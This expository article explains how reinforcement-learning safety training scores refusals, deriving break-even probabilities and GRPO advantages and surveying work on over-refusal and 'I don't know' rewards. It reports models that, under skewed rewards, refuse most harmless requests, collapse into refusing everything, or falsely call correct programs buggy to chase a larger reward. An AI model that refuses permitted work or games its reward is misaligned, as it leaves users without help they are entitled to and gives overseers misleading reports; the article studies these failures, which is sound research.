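# Where refusals should sit on the reward scale in safety training

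## How a refusal gets its reward

Developers train chat models to refuse some requests, such as those for help building a weapon. Much of this training is reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, a scoring procedure gives each answer a number (the reward), and an algorithm adjusts the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. A refusal is also an answer, so the developer has to decide where its reward lies between that of a harmful answer and that of a fully helpful one. The model may turn away people with ordinary questions if refusals score too high, or help people it should have turned away if they score too low.

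### Five answers to one request

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025), a paper from OpenAI, discusses a user who wants to set off a firework charge electrically from a distance and asks for the exact specifications without giving a reason. OpenAI's shorter public account, which has the same title, says the user could be preparing a Fourth of July display, working on a school project or building explosives. Such a request is called dual-use because the answer has both legitimate and harmful uses and the user's intent is unclear.

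OpenAI's o3 model answered the question in full. When the researchers asked for the same information in blunter words, o3 refused in a single sentence. GPT-5, a later model, declined to give the specifications even for the milder wording, but it explained why, pointed to the safety standards and the manufacturer's documentation, and offered to draft a checklist of questions for the supplier. These are three of the five possible kinds of answer.

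| Kind of answer | What the user gets |
|---|---|
| Hard refusal | A short statement that the model will not help |
| Refusal with redirection | A refusal, the reason for it, and safe alternatives such as the supplier checklist |
| Partial compliance | A general account of how display crews fire charges from a distance, without the figures that could do harm |
| Evasive hedging | A few vague sentences about how the set-up depends on many factors, with no sign that the model is holding anything back |
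| Full answer | All the specifications |

The developer has to decide which of these responses should score higher, and by how much, without knowing whether the display crew or the bomb builder is asking. The full answer is the best response if it goes to the crew and the worst if it goes to the bomb builder. The hard refusal is safe with both but useless to the crew.

Researchers who grade finished models do not agree on the order either. Yuan and colleagues rate the helpfulness of safe answers from 1 to 4: a hard refusal gets 1, general safety advice gets 2, a partial answer or a reply that offers concrete alternatives gets 3, and a full answer gets 4. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023), a test for needless refusals, counts a reply that only suggests alternatives as a full refusal. GPT-5's reply about the fireworks could therefore earn a 3 on the first scale and count as a full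 refusal on the second. Evasive hedging is even harder to place. *XSTest* counts any direct attempt at the question as full compliance, however inaccurate or irrelevant it is, so a vague enough answer could pass as a helpful one. When grades are used as training rewards, such differences change the model's behavior as well as its reported scores.

### Where the number comes from

A language model starts out as a predictor of text. Developers first turn it into an assistant by supervised fine-tuning, which trains it to reproduce the answers in example conversations. For safety topics, Yuan and colleagues produced these examples by giving another model requests together with the written safety policy and recording its reasoning and answers. They discarded the examples that a judge model rated unsafe. They then trained the new model on the remaining requests, reasoning and answers, but left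 out the policy text so that it would learn to recall the policy by itself.

Fine-tuning of this kind only shows the model what to write. An example in which the assistant redirects the firework user doesn't show whether a partial answer would have been nearly as good or much worse. Reinforcement learning, the next stage, provides that information because the model writes its own answers and receives a reward for each. As Nathan Lambert's RLHF Book explains, the reward usually applies to the whole answer. For example, a reply that apologizes in its first line but gives the specifications in its last receives a single reward.

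One source of rewards is a reward model, a second model that developers train on comparisons. For each request, a person or another model picks the better of two answers, and the reward model learns to give the chosen answer a higher score. The standard formula turns the difference between two scores into the probability that answer 1 beats answer 2:

$$P(\text{1 beats 2}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_1 - r_2)}}$$

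A difference of 1 in score corresponds to a preference of about 73%, and a difference of 3 to about 95%. The reward model learns a refusal's score from comparisons, so the score depends on which pairs the developer collected. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), the report on a small NVIDIA model, describes two kinds of pairs. For harmful requests, the chosen answer is safe and the rejected one is unsafe, while for safe requests, the chosen answer is a safe reply and the rejected one is a needless refusal. These pairs cover the clear cases, but they do not directly compare a hard refusal with a redirection or a partial answer when all three are safe, so the reward model has to extrapolate.

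The other source of reward is a grader, a language model that applies written rules. Mu, Helyar and colleagues at OpenAI used graders in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024) after they had trouble with human comparisons. In one of their experiments, annotators had favored replies about self-harm that gave the number of a US suicide hotline, which is useless to people elsewhere. The team broke its policy down into yes-or-no statements, such as whether the answer refuses, whether it contains an apology and whether it is judgmental toward the user. The grader estimates the probability that each statement is true. The final reward is a weighted sum of these estimates plus the score from a reward model that measures only helpfulness. With this method, the developer explicitly decides how a refusal ranks. The method also depends heavily on the grader's accuracy, which, on answers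 the researchers had labeled by hand, was about 44% for the smallest grader they tried and about 94% for the largest.

Both sources are imperfect stand-ins for what the developer wants, and a model that chases a flawed score for long enough finds the flaws. Developers therefore often subtract a penalty that grows as the model's behavior drifts away from the starting model. In symbols, training maximizes

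$$\text{expected reward} - \beta \cdot D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{current model} \,\|\, \text{starting model})$$

where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart the two models' probabilities for the same text are, and the developer sets β. With a large β, a model that refused often after fine-tuning will go on refusing often unless the reward gives it a strong push. According to the RLHF Book, many developers who train models to reason have switched the penalty off, which leaves more of the outcome to the reward.

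### How GRPO compares answers

A reward means little until the algorithm has something to compare it with. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese lab DeepSeek introduced in 2024, makes the comparison in a simple way. The model answers the same request several times, and each answer's advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

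where $r_i$ is the reward of answer $i$ and $G$ is the number of answers in the group. Training makes an answer with a positive advantage more likely and an answer with a negative advantage less likely.

Suppose the model answers the firework question four times, with two hard refusals and two full answers. The developer has set the reward at 0.5 for a hard refusal and 0 for a full answer, which the policy treats as harmful here. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.25, so each refusal has an advantage of +1 and each full answer has an advantage of −1, and the model learns to refuse. Later, the model has stopped giving full answers, and a new group consists of two hard refusals and two partial answers, which earn 0.8 each. The mean is now 0.65 and the standard deviation is 0.15, so each refusal has an advantage of −1. Training now pushes the model away from the same refusals it reinforced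 before, even though their reward is still 0.5, because the other answers in the group earn more.

If the developer adds 10 to every reward in a group, or doubles them all, the advantages stay the same, so a refusal's reward matters only relative to the rewards of the other answers. If all the answers in a group earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that request. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), which used a close relative of GRPO, removed such requests beforehand. It sampled eight answers to each request and dropped any request where all eight were safe or all eight were unsafe.

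When a group contains only two different rewards, dividing by the standard deviation cancels out the size of the gap between them. In the first group above, a refusal worth 0.1 would therefore have had the same advantage of +1 as a refusal worth 0.5. The size of the gap starts to matter when the group contains a third reward value. It always matters in Dr. GRPO, a variant that leaves out the division.

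### Why training needs several kinds of request

The choice of requests matters as much as the choice of scores. If a developer trains only on harmful requests and gives a reward of 1 for any safe answer, a model that refuses everything gets the maximum reward on every request, so it has no incentive to be selective.

The Qwen team ran this experiment on the small model Qwen3-4B. All the training requests were harmful, and the reward was 1 if a safety classifier judged both the model's reasoning and its answer safe, and 0 otherwise. Refusals on the test set rose from 12.9% to 96.6%. The test set had 2,000 harmful requests and 210 benign ones, so a model that refused every harmful request and no benign ones would have a refusal rate of about 90%. If the reported rate covers the whole set, the trained model must also have refused more than 60% of the benign requests. When the team kept the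 harmful training requests but added a helpfulness score and a penalty for refusing to the reward, refusals fell to 5.3%, and a separate classifier still rated 98.1% of the answers safe.

*Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025) describes a similar failure in early training runs that used only harmful requests. The reward soon stopped rising, the answers became short, and the model began to refuse harmless and ambiguous requests as well. The researchers kept the safety reward for harmful requests and added harmless ones, which a separate reward model scored for helpfulness, so refusing a harmless request no longer earned a reward.

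Training only on harmless requests is just as bad, because it gives the model no reason to refuse. Mixing harmful and harmless requests solves the easy part of the problem, but a model can do well on such a mixture by sorting each request as harmful or harmless. This sorting fails on dual-use requests. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) points out that many ambiguous requests have both a harmful and a benign reading, and that a model may refuse them even though a safe and useful answer exists. Training has to include some of these requests to teach anything about the middle rows of the table. Mu and colleagues included boundary cases in their 6,700 training conversations for a related reason. For example, a user may ask the model to classify a hateful text, which is different from asking it to write one.

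### Two ways to be wrong

A safety-trained model can make two kinds of error. The rate of unsafe answers is the share of harmful requests that the model answers in a way that breaks the safety policy. The over-refusal rate is the share of requests that the model should have answered but refused. A model can bring the first rate to zero by refusing everything and the second by refusing nothing, so both are needed to judge it. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) covers both kinds of request for a current model, which refuses or steers away from 88.9% of harmful requests and complies with 81.5% of harmless ones.

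Two public test sets for over-refusal are widely used. XSTest contains 250 safe questions worded like unsafe ones, and 200 unsafe questions for contrast. For example, a model should explain how to kill a Python process (a running program) but not how to kill a person. OR-Bench (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) contains 80,000 machine-written safe requests that models are likely to refuse, a harder subset of about 1,000, and 600 toxic requests to identify models that answer everything. Cui and colleagues built it partly because XSTest had become too easy; Llama-3-70b already answered nearly all of XSTest's safe questions properly.

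In a test of 32 models, those that rejected more toxic requests also tended to reject more safe ones, with a rank correlation of 0.89. We can't tell from this correlation how much of the pattern comes from how refusals were scored in training, because the models also differed in their data and in many other ways.

Cui and colleagues define over-refusal as giving no helpful response when a safe and plausible answer was possible. By that definition, a hard refusal of the firework question is an error if a safe general answer exists, even though the full answer would also be an error.

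### Four views on the score

Developers and researchers mainly score refusals in four ways. Some give a refusal full marks whenever refusing was correct. Mu and colleagues rank the types of response for each kind of request and score a refusal by its rank. Safe-completion, OpenAI's training method for GPT-5, scores all answers, including refusals, on how safe and helpful their content is. Safe RLHF, a method from 2023, rewards helpfulness and sets a separate limit on harm, so a refusal's value depends on both.

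## How the refusal score sets the point at which a model refuses

The trade-off is the same under all four views. A full answer to the firework question might help someone build a bomb, while a refusal might leave a display crew without the help it needs. The refusal's score determines how likely harm must be before training favors refusing.

### The break-even probability

Let $H$ be the reward for a helpful answer that does no harm, $D$ the reward for a harmful answer, $R$ the reward for a refusal, and $p$ the probability that answering would be harmful. Answering earns $D$ with probability $p$ and $H$ otherwise, so its expected reward is

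$$pD + (1-p)H = H - p(H-D)$$

Refusing earns $R$ in either case. It pays better when $R > H - p(H-D)$, and solving for $p$ gives

$$p > \frac{H-R}{H-D}$$

The fraction on the right is the break-even probability. A model that maximizes expected reward refuses above it and answers below it. The refusal position, $(R-D)/(H-D)$, is the refusal's score on a scale where a harmful answer scores 0 and a helpful one scores 1. The break-even probability is 1 minus this position, so raising the position by 0.1 lowers the break-even probability by ten percentage points.

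| Harmful answer | Refusal | Helpful answer | Refusal position | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 1/2 = 50% |
| −1 | 1/3 | 1 | 0.67 | (2/3)/2 = 33% |
| −10 | 0 | 1 | 0.91 | 1/11 = 9% |

If the model estimates a 20% chance that the firework answer will cause harm, it answers under the first two sets of rewards and refuses under the third. In the third row the refusal still earns 0, but it now sits near the top of the scale because the harsher penalty has lowered the bottom. The developer could get the same 9% threshold by keeping the harmful answer at −1 and rewarding a refusal with about 0.82.

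### When the refusal score depends on the request

Many training schemes pay more for refusing a harmful request than for refusing a harmless one. Call the reward $R_m$ when the request is malicious and $R_b$ when it is benign. Refusing is now uncertain too, and it pays better than answering when

$$pR_m + (1-p)R_b > pD + (1-p)H$$

Collecting the terms in $p$ on one side and those in $1-p$ on the other gives $p(R_m-D) > (1-p)(H-R_b)$, and so

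$$p > \frac{H-R_b}{(H-R_b)+(R_m-D)}$$

Here $H-R_b$ is the reward a model loses by refusing needlessly, and $R_m-D$ is the reward it gains by refusing correctly. If $R_b$ and $R_m$ are equal, the formula reduces to the first one.

In a scheme that gives full marks for a correct refusal ($H=1$, $R_m=1$, $D=0$), the break-even is 50% if a needless refusal earns nothing, 33% if it earns 0.5, and 0.1/1.1, or about 9%, if it earns 0.9. A reward model that scores needless refusals almost as high as help therefore makes a model as cautious as a penalty of −10 for harm would, although none of its scores looks extreme.

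*Mitigating the Safety-utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* (2026) gives scores from which we can calculate a break-even. A safe answer earns 1.5 on harmful requests and 0.5 on sensitive requests that the model should answer, where compliance adds 1.0. Unsafe answers earn nothing for safety. That makes $H=1.5$, $R_b=0.5$, $R_m=1.5$ and $D=0$, so the break-even is 1/2.5, or 40%. This calculation ignores two other terms in the scheme: a deduction of 0.4 for each faulty attempt to look up a safety rule, and a rule that sets the whole reward to 0 if the model invents a safety rule it never looked up.

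*Abstain-R1* (2026) uses factual questions, some of which have no answer, and varies the penalty for declining an answerable one, the counterpart of $R_b$. With no penalty, the model declined far too many answerable questions and its accuracy on them dropped sharply. A penalty of 1 gave higher accuracy and fewer false refusals than a penalty of 0.5, and the model still handled the unanswerable questions well.

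### What rescaling the rewards changes

Adding a constant to every reward or doubling them all changes neither the break-even nor GRPO's advantages, because each formula divides one difference between rewards by another. Rewards of −1, 0 and 1 are therefore equivalent to rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1. But doubling only the rewards on harmful requests does change the break-even. With $H=R_m=1$ and $R_b=D=0$, it falls from 50% to 33%.

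The equivalence also assumes that nothing else affects the total. The penalty for drifting away from the starting model usually does. For a model that can adjust its behavior on each request separately, Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, derive where training settles:

$$\ln\frac{a}{1-a} = \ln\frac{a_0}{1-a_0} + \frac{\Delta}{\beta}$$

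Here $a_0$ and $a$ are the probabilities of answering before and after training, $\Delta$ is the expected reward of answering minus that of refusing, and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. With rewards of −1, 0 and 1, a strong penalty of $\beta=0.1$, and a starting model that refuses 90% of the time, the trained model refuses more often than it answers once $p$ exceeds 39%, not 50%. If the developer multiplies the three rewards by ten and keeps $\beta$ the same, this threshold rises to 49%.

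Other penalties work similarly. In the scheme with the 40% break-even, doubling the safety and compliance scores would halve the relative weight of the 0.4 deduction. Even adding a constant to only the ordinary scores would matter, because it would widen the gap between them and the fixed 0 for invented rules.

Adding other terms to the reward can also change how often a model refuses, even if the refusal score stays the same. Rajapakse and de Rijke (2026), in *Reward Shaping for Robust Refusal in Small Language Models*, trained a model to answer from supplied documents and to refuse when the documents lacked the answer. Answers and refusals alike earned a bonus if right and an equal penalty if wrong, so the break-even stayed at 50%. Before training, the model wrongly refused an average of 9.9% of answerable questions when it had only relevant documents. Training raised this to 35.9%, or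 to 28.2% when the researchers added a reward for reasoning that was relevant to the question. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* describes an interaction with a drift penalty that covered both harmful and harmless requests. Pressure to clean up the reasoning on harmful requests continued after the answers were already safe, which made over-refusal worse.

### A partial answer as a third option

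So far the model has had only two choices. If a harmful answer scores 0, a refusal 0.5 and a helpful full answer 1, the model switches from answering to refusing when the probability $p$ that the user is malicious reaches 50%. A third choice is the partial answer to the firework question, which leaves out the figures. We can assume it earns 0.8 with a benign user, because the crew gets less from it than from the specifications, and 0.4 with a malicious one, because the bomb builder learns a little more from it than from a refusal. Its expected reward is then $0.8-0.4p$, while the full answer's is $1-p$.

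The partial answer scores higher than the full one when $p$ is above 1/3, and higher than the refusal when $p$ is below 3/4. The model now gives the full answer when $p$ is below 1/3, gives the partial answer when it is between 1/3 and 3/4, and refuses when it is above 3/4.

| Expected reward | $p$ = 10% | $p$ = 50% | $p$ = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Partial answer (0.8 or 0.4) | 0.76 | 0.60 | 0.44 |
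| Partial answer, scored lower (0.6 or 0.2) | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| Refusal | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

If the developer lowers both of the partial answer's scores by 0.2, the partial answer beats the full answer only above 67% and the refusal only below 25%. No value of $p$ meets both conditions, so the best policy never uses the partial answer and again switches from the full answer to the refusal at 50%. In this example, the partial answer is useful only if it earns more than 0.5 when $p$ is 50%.

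A partial answer can also score too high. If it earned 0.7 whether or not the user was malicious, the model would give it whenever $p$ exceeded 30% and would never refuse. This would be reasonable for the requests Yuan and colleagues have in mind, which a model can safely answer at a high level but not in full detail. In their study of dangerous biological information, they tie the danger directly to how detailed and actionable the answer is. But if even an outline would help an attacker, a partial answer should score close to 0 when the user is malicious.

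### The same rule for "I don't know"

The reasoning behind the break-even is much older than language models. C. K. Chow worked out when a pattern-recognition system should reject an input instead of guessing its class in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) states Chow's rule for a system with two classes. If the penalty is 1 for a mistake and $c$ for a rejection, the system should reject whenever neither class has a probability above $1-c$. With $c=0.2$, it should choose a class only if that class has a probability above 80%. Setting $D=-1$, $R=-c$ and $H=0$ in the first formula gives the same result, because the break-even probability of a mistake is then $c$.

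Language models face this choice when they are unsure of a fact. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) point out that most tests award 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, so a guess never scores worse than "I don't know" and may score better. They propose telling the model how confident it must be to answer. For a required confidence $t$, a correct answer scores 1, "I don't know" scores 0 and a wrong answer scores $-t/(1-t)$. If the required confidence is 90%, a wrong answer loses 9 points, and answering breaks even with "I don't know" when the probability of error is 10%.

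Telling a model the penalty for a wrong answer may not be enough to make it abstain. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, told eleven leading models that a wrong answer would lose them between 1 and 100 points. The models typically abstained on fewer than 1% of questions, while more than 10% of their answers were wrong. The researchers then put the penalty into the training reward of a small model that solved logic puzzles. Without a penalty, the model answered almost everything and got about 15% wrong. With a penalty of 1, it abstained on about 60% of the hard puzzles and 10% of the easy ones, and errors fell below 2%.

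*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) fixed the reward at 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, and varied the reward for abstaining. The outcomes below are for an eight-billion-parameter model that answered questions using retrieved documents.

| Reward for "I don't know" | Break-even probability of error | Correct | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 75% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
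| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

The model abstained more as the break-even fell, as the formula predicts. Wei and colleagues prefer a reward of 0 because it gave the best score when they subtracted wrong answers from correct ones. An abstention also scores 0 on that measure, so it favors the model trained with that reward. If each abstention counted for half a point, the model in the last row would lead by about 52 to 49. The right reward depends on how much an abstention is worth to the model's users.

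*TIAR* (2026) objects that the rewards 1, 0 and −1 make the model switch from answering to abstaining at a 50% success rate on every question. It proposes an abstention reward that varies with the model's success, which is 1 when all of the model's attempts at a question fail, 0 when half fail and −1 when all succeed. With these values, abstaining still becomes the better choice below 50%, but making the worse choice loses twice as much expected reward as before.

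### Where harm differs from error

Factual questions like these have a reference answer, so a program can check the model's reply. Harm is harder to check because it depends on the user. A grader that sees only the text gives the firework specifications the same label whoever receives them. So in training, $p$ is the probability that the grader will call the answer harmful, which may differ from the share of users who would misuse it. If the grader always marks firework specifications as unsafe, the model learns to refuse the question even if 99 out of 100 people who ask are running firework displays. The break-even probability matters only for requests whose label the model can't predict. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge a related gap in their theory, which does not cover questions whose right answer depends on something the user left out.

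Harms also vary in size far more than the wrong answers in these experiments, which all carry the same penalty. With a refusal at 0 and help at 1, a harm of −1 gives a break-even of 50%, while a harm of −99 gives 1%. A developer who uses one value of $D$ for all requests sets the same break-even for a small firework as for a pathogen. Kalai and colleagues considered matching penalties to real-world harm but judged it impractical, since the harm depends on the problem, the application and the users. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) attempts something similar for cybersecurity. It rates a request on five properties: how much the answer would contribute to an attack, how risky that attack is, how technically complex the task is, how much the answer would help defenders, and how often legitimate users make such requests. The frequency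 of legitimate use affects $p$, the risk of the attack affects $D$, and the benefit to defenders affects $H$.

Experiments on "I don't know" may still tell us something about safety refusals, because the two overlap inside the model. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared the internal activity of six models on matched requests. A simple classifier trained to tell requests that call for a safety refusal from harmless ones also picked out questions beyond the model's knowledge with 80% to 86% accuracy. A classifier trained on the knowledge questions reached only 58% to 63% on the safety requests, where guessing would give 50%. This suggests some caution in applying results from factual questions to safety.

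### What the formulas assume

Both formulas assume that the model estimates $p$ well enough to put it on the correct side of the break-even, which is all that affects the decision. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and that separate thresholds for different classes can do better.

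*Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (Jha, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the possible effects of poor estimates. It trained two small models on multiple-choice medical questions, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one.

| Reward for "I don't know" | Break-even probability of error | Granite abstains | Qwen abstains |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 75% | 0% | 0% |
| −0.25 | 62.5% | 7% | 6.5% |
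| 0 | 50% | 78% | 16% |
| 0.3 | 35% | 100% | 41% |

Before training, Granite got 53% of the questions wrong. A model that couldn't tell its good answers from its bad ones would give every question a 53% chance of a wrong answer, so it would switch from answering everything to refusing everything once the break-even chance fell below 53%. Granite came close to this pattern. Qwen, which started with 32.5% wrong, changed more gradually. At the highest refusal reward, its wrong answers fell by 22 percentage points and its correct ones by about 20. The test set had only about 100 questions, so these percentages are approximate.

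A model's wording is a poor guide to its estimates. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), about 75% of wrong answers contained no hedge, and hedging separated right answers from wrong ones only slightly better than chance. Even a good internal estimate of harm may not influence the decision to refuse. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports that transplanting internal activity between matched requests in the model OLMo-3 reproduced about two thirds of the possible effect on its judgments of harm but only about a quarter of the possible effect on its refusals.

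The other assumption is that training reaches the best policy for the rewards. He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, trained one model to follow whatever confidence target the prompt stated, after an earlier attempt had failed partly because GRPO's normalization hid the size of the penalties. As the target rose from 10% to 90%, abstentions rose from about 19% to 49%, and accuracy on the answered questions rose from about 68% to 81%, still nine points below the 90% target.

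Training can also miss the best policy. When Jha and colleagues trained Granite on open-ended math problems with an abstention reward of −0.25, it never abstained. The untrained model had almost never written "I don't know", so training had nothing to reinforce. The puzzle-solving model of Mohamadi and colleagues instead abstained from everything at a penalty of 20. The break-even error rate at that penalty is about 5%, and a model trained with a penalty of 10 answered most of the easy puzzles with fewer errors than that, so abstaining from everything was not the best policy.

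Che and colleagues produced such a collapse deliberately. They trained a small model on a mix of easy questions, which it answered well, and many hard ones, which it answered badly, so that answering lost points on average. Within ten training steps, the median probability of answering a set of easy questions fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less, although the model still got 94% to 97% of them right when forced to answer. When they removed the reward signal from the hard questions, the median stayed at 1.000. Training on the hard questions had affected the easy ones because the same parameters govern both. In these runs the model chose between answering and refusing with its first word, and nobody has tested whether the same collapse happens with free-form refusals.

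Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, tested the break-even point more directly. Their models could take a guaranteed reward or attempt an answer that earned a reward only if a checker accepted it. In one of the seven set-ups, the guaranteed reward was for saying "I don't know" to a grade-school math problem. As the simple break-even rule predicts, models in every set-up kept attempting answers whenever the expected reward for an attempt, measured before training, exceeded the guaranteed one. Some also did so when the expected reward was slightly lower, because practice raised their success rate during training.

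It failed when the reward for attempts was very large. In the programming set-ups, a model received a guaranteed reward for calling a program correct, or a larger one for calling it buggy and giving an input that made it fail. When the expected reward for finding a bug was three times the guaranteed one, two models called about half of the correct programs buggy. A large reward for refusing harmful requests could likewise lead a model to refuse harmless ones, and neither break-even formula would predict this, because both treat each request separately.

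## View one: a correct refusal earns the top score

The simplest way to score refusals is to decide from the request whether the model should help, then give full marks for the right decision. A refusal earns the highest reward available on a harmful request and little or nothing on a harmless one, where a helpful answer earns the most.

| Response | Request labeled harmful | Request labeled harmless |
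|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 1 | 0 |
| Full answer | 0 | 1 |

These are the scores that gave a break-even probability of 50% in the previous section.

### Why developers give full marks

Many requests are easy to label. Developers rarely disagree about how a model should respond to someone who wants to learn to steal wallets, and public collections already contain such requests. Grading is also simple, because an ordinary content classifier can check whether an answer is harmful, and nobody has to judge whether a redirection is better than a hard refusal.

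The scheme also makes the model predictable where mistakes do the most harm. If a refusal earns the maximum score on a plainly malicious request, a more inventive response can't score higher. Yuan and colleagues argue against this kind of training, but they call it a strong mitigation for explicitly malicious prompts.

Finally, under this view, a harmful answer earns no credit for being well written. If a developer averaged separate safety and helpfulness scores, clear and accurate instructions for a bomb would score 0 for safety and 1 for helpfulness, while a hard refusal would score 1 and 0. Both would average 0.5, so training would not favor the refusal. Few developers would choose that average on purpose, but a reward model trained on general preferences may mix safety and quality in unintended proportions.

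### The training behind o1 and o3

OpenAI trained its earlier ChatGPT models this way. According to Yuan and colleagues, the models learned a refusal boundary, meaning they either complied fully or refused outright depending on the user's intent.

OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a step the company added for its o-series reasoning models, which include o1 and o3. OpenAI taught the models the text of its safety policies and trained them to reason about that text before answering. The model works out what the user is asking for, recalls the relevant policy and then drafts a reply. According to BlueDot Impact, an organization that teaches courses on AI safety, the reward came from a judge model that scored each response against the policy. A refusal would therefore score well where the policy called for one. This arrangement lets the developer change what counts as a correct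 refusal by editing the policy, without relabeling the requests.

The system card for o3-mini, OpenAI's report on the model's safety tests, lists "training in refusal behavior for harmful requests" among the measures the model inherited. For o3, OpenAI tested whether the model gave harmful answers and whether it refused harmless requests on alarming topics, such as translating "How do I build a bomb?" into Spanish. The first test checked only whether an answer broke the policy, so a hard refusal and a redirection would both pass.

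OpenAI has since moved to safe-completion training and found GPT-5 both safer and more helpful than o3. It did not disclose the details of the o-series procedure, so researchers who published their rewards provide better evidence on giving correct refusals the top score.

### TARS: one reward for harmful requests, another for the rest

*Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* gives such a recipe, called TARS (Training Adaptive Reasoners for Safety). In early runs that used only harmful requests, the model learned to refuse indiscriminately. The final version uses two rewards.

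On harmful requests, OpenAI's moderation tool rates the answer from 0 to 1 in several categories, such as harassment and violence. If every rating is below 0.1, the answer earns 1. Otherwise it earns 1 minus the highest rating, so an answer whose highest rating is 0.7 for violence earns 0.3. On harmless requests, a general reward model scores how well the answer does the task, and a formula maps that score to the range from 0 to 1. An answer in the wrong format earns 0 in both cases.

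The researchers lightly fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on reasoning that a larger model, DeepSeek-R1, had written about harmful requests. They then ran GRPO on 2,000 requests, training five versions with the share of harmful requests set between 10% and 90%. They tested safety with automated attacks that try to extract harmful answers, and over-refusal with XSTest's safe questions.

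A larger share of harmful requests made the models safer but also made them refuse more. The break-even formula suggests that this is because the mix changes $p$ for requests the model can't tell apart, while the scores stay the same. If 70% of the training requests that look alike to the model are labeled harmful, then $p$ is 70% for all of them. The developer can therefore adjust caution by changing the mix as well as the scores, even if a correct refusal always earns the top score.

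The researchers also tried using the general reward model for every request, including harmful ones. They prefer the split rewards, although both approaches gave nearly the same trade-off between safety and refusals. The split rewards produced a wider range of models along that trade-off, including safer ones that refused more. A developer who wants a very cautious model can get one this way, but probably won't avoid the trade-off.

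*Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues, 2026) adapts the TARS requests and also splits the rewards. To help safety training survive later fine-tuning, it changes GRPO to put more weight on the worst answers in each group. When most answers to a harmless request are helpful, a refusal earns close to zero and so gets much of that weight. Models trained this way earned higher rewards on harmless requests than models trained with ordinary GRPO. The same scores can therefore lead to different amounts of over-refusal, depending on the algorithm.

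### Paying for refusals or for harmlessness

The TARS reward differs from the table at the start of this section in that its moderation tool checks whether the answer is harmful, not whether the model refused. A redirection, a safe partial answer and even a blank reply therefore all earn the same full marks as a refusal.

This matters for the firework question. Suppose a full answer earns 1 if the request carries the harmless label and 0 if it carries the harmful one. A partial answer earns 0.7 under the harmless label, and a refusal earns 0.1. Under the harmful label, a refusal earns 1. What the partial answer earns there depends on the grader: 1 if the grader looks for harm and finds none, and 0 if it looks for a refusal and finds none. The best response for each probability of the harmful label is then:

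| Probability of the harmful label | Grader looks for harm | Grader looks for a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Below 23% | Full answer | Full answer |
| 23% to 47% | Partial answer | Full answer |
| Above 47% | Partial answer | Refusal |

With the harm-checking grader, the partial answer beats the refusal whenever the probability of a harmful label is below 100%, because it scores the same if the request is labeled harmful and higher if it is labeled harmless. With the refusal-checking grader, the partial answer is never the best choice. Two developers who both say they give full marks for a correct refusal may therefore train quite different models.

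The TARS models seem to have used some of this freedom. On a test set of harmful requests, the version trained on equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests averaged 165 tokens (words or pieces of words) per answer to requests for hate speech, but 609 to requests for advice that calls for a qualified professional. Answers of around 600 tokens are unlikely to be hard refusals. When a user asked about removing a car's driver-assistance system, for example, the model discussed the legal implications, the need for a professional and the reasons an owner might want to remove it. But length alone doesn't show that such answers are safe or useful.

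### Beacon: when the model never tries a refusal

A top score for refusing can influence training only if the model sometimes refuses. In *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) first ran plain GRPO on harmful requests with a binary reward, which recorded only whether an answer was safe. The models wrote eight answers to each request, and in half of the groups all eight were unsafe. The models learned nothing from those groups because their answers all earned the same reward.

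If the model answers a request safely with probability $s$, the chance that a group of $G$ answers contains both safe and unsafe ones is

$$1 - s^G - (1-s)^G$$

For groups of eight, this is 99% when $s$ is 50%, 34% when $s$ is 5%, and 8% when $s$ is 1%. The model therefore learns least from the requests on which it most needs to improve. For the same reason, Granite failed to learn to write "I don't know".

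GRPO often includes a bonus for variety in the answers. When all the answers to a request earn the same reward, only this bonus and the drift penalty change the model. Chen and colleagues prove that if every answer within the model's reach is unsafe, the two terms make the probabilities of those answers more equal. If the terms have equal weight, two unsafe answers with probabilities of 80% and 20% would move to 67% and 33%. In the experiments, the rate of unsafe answers to difficult requests stayed high while the answers grew more diverse.

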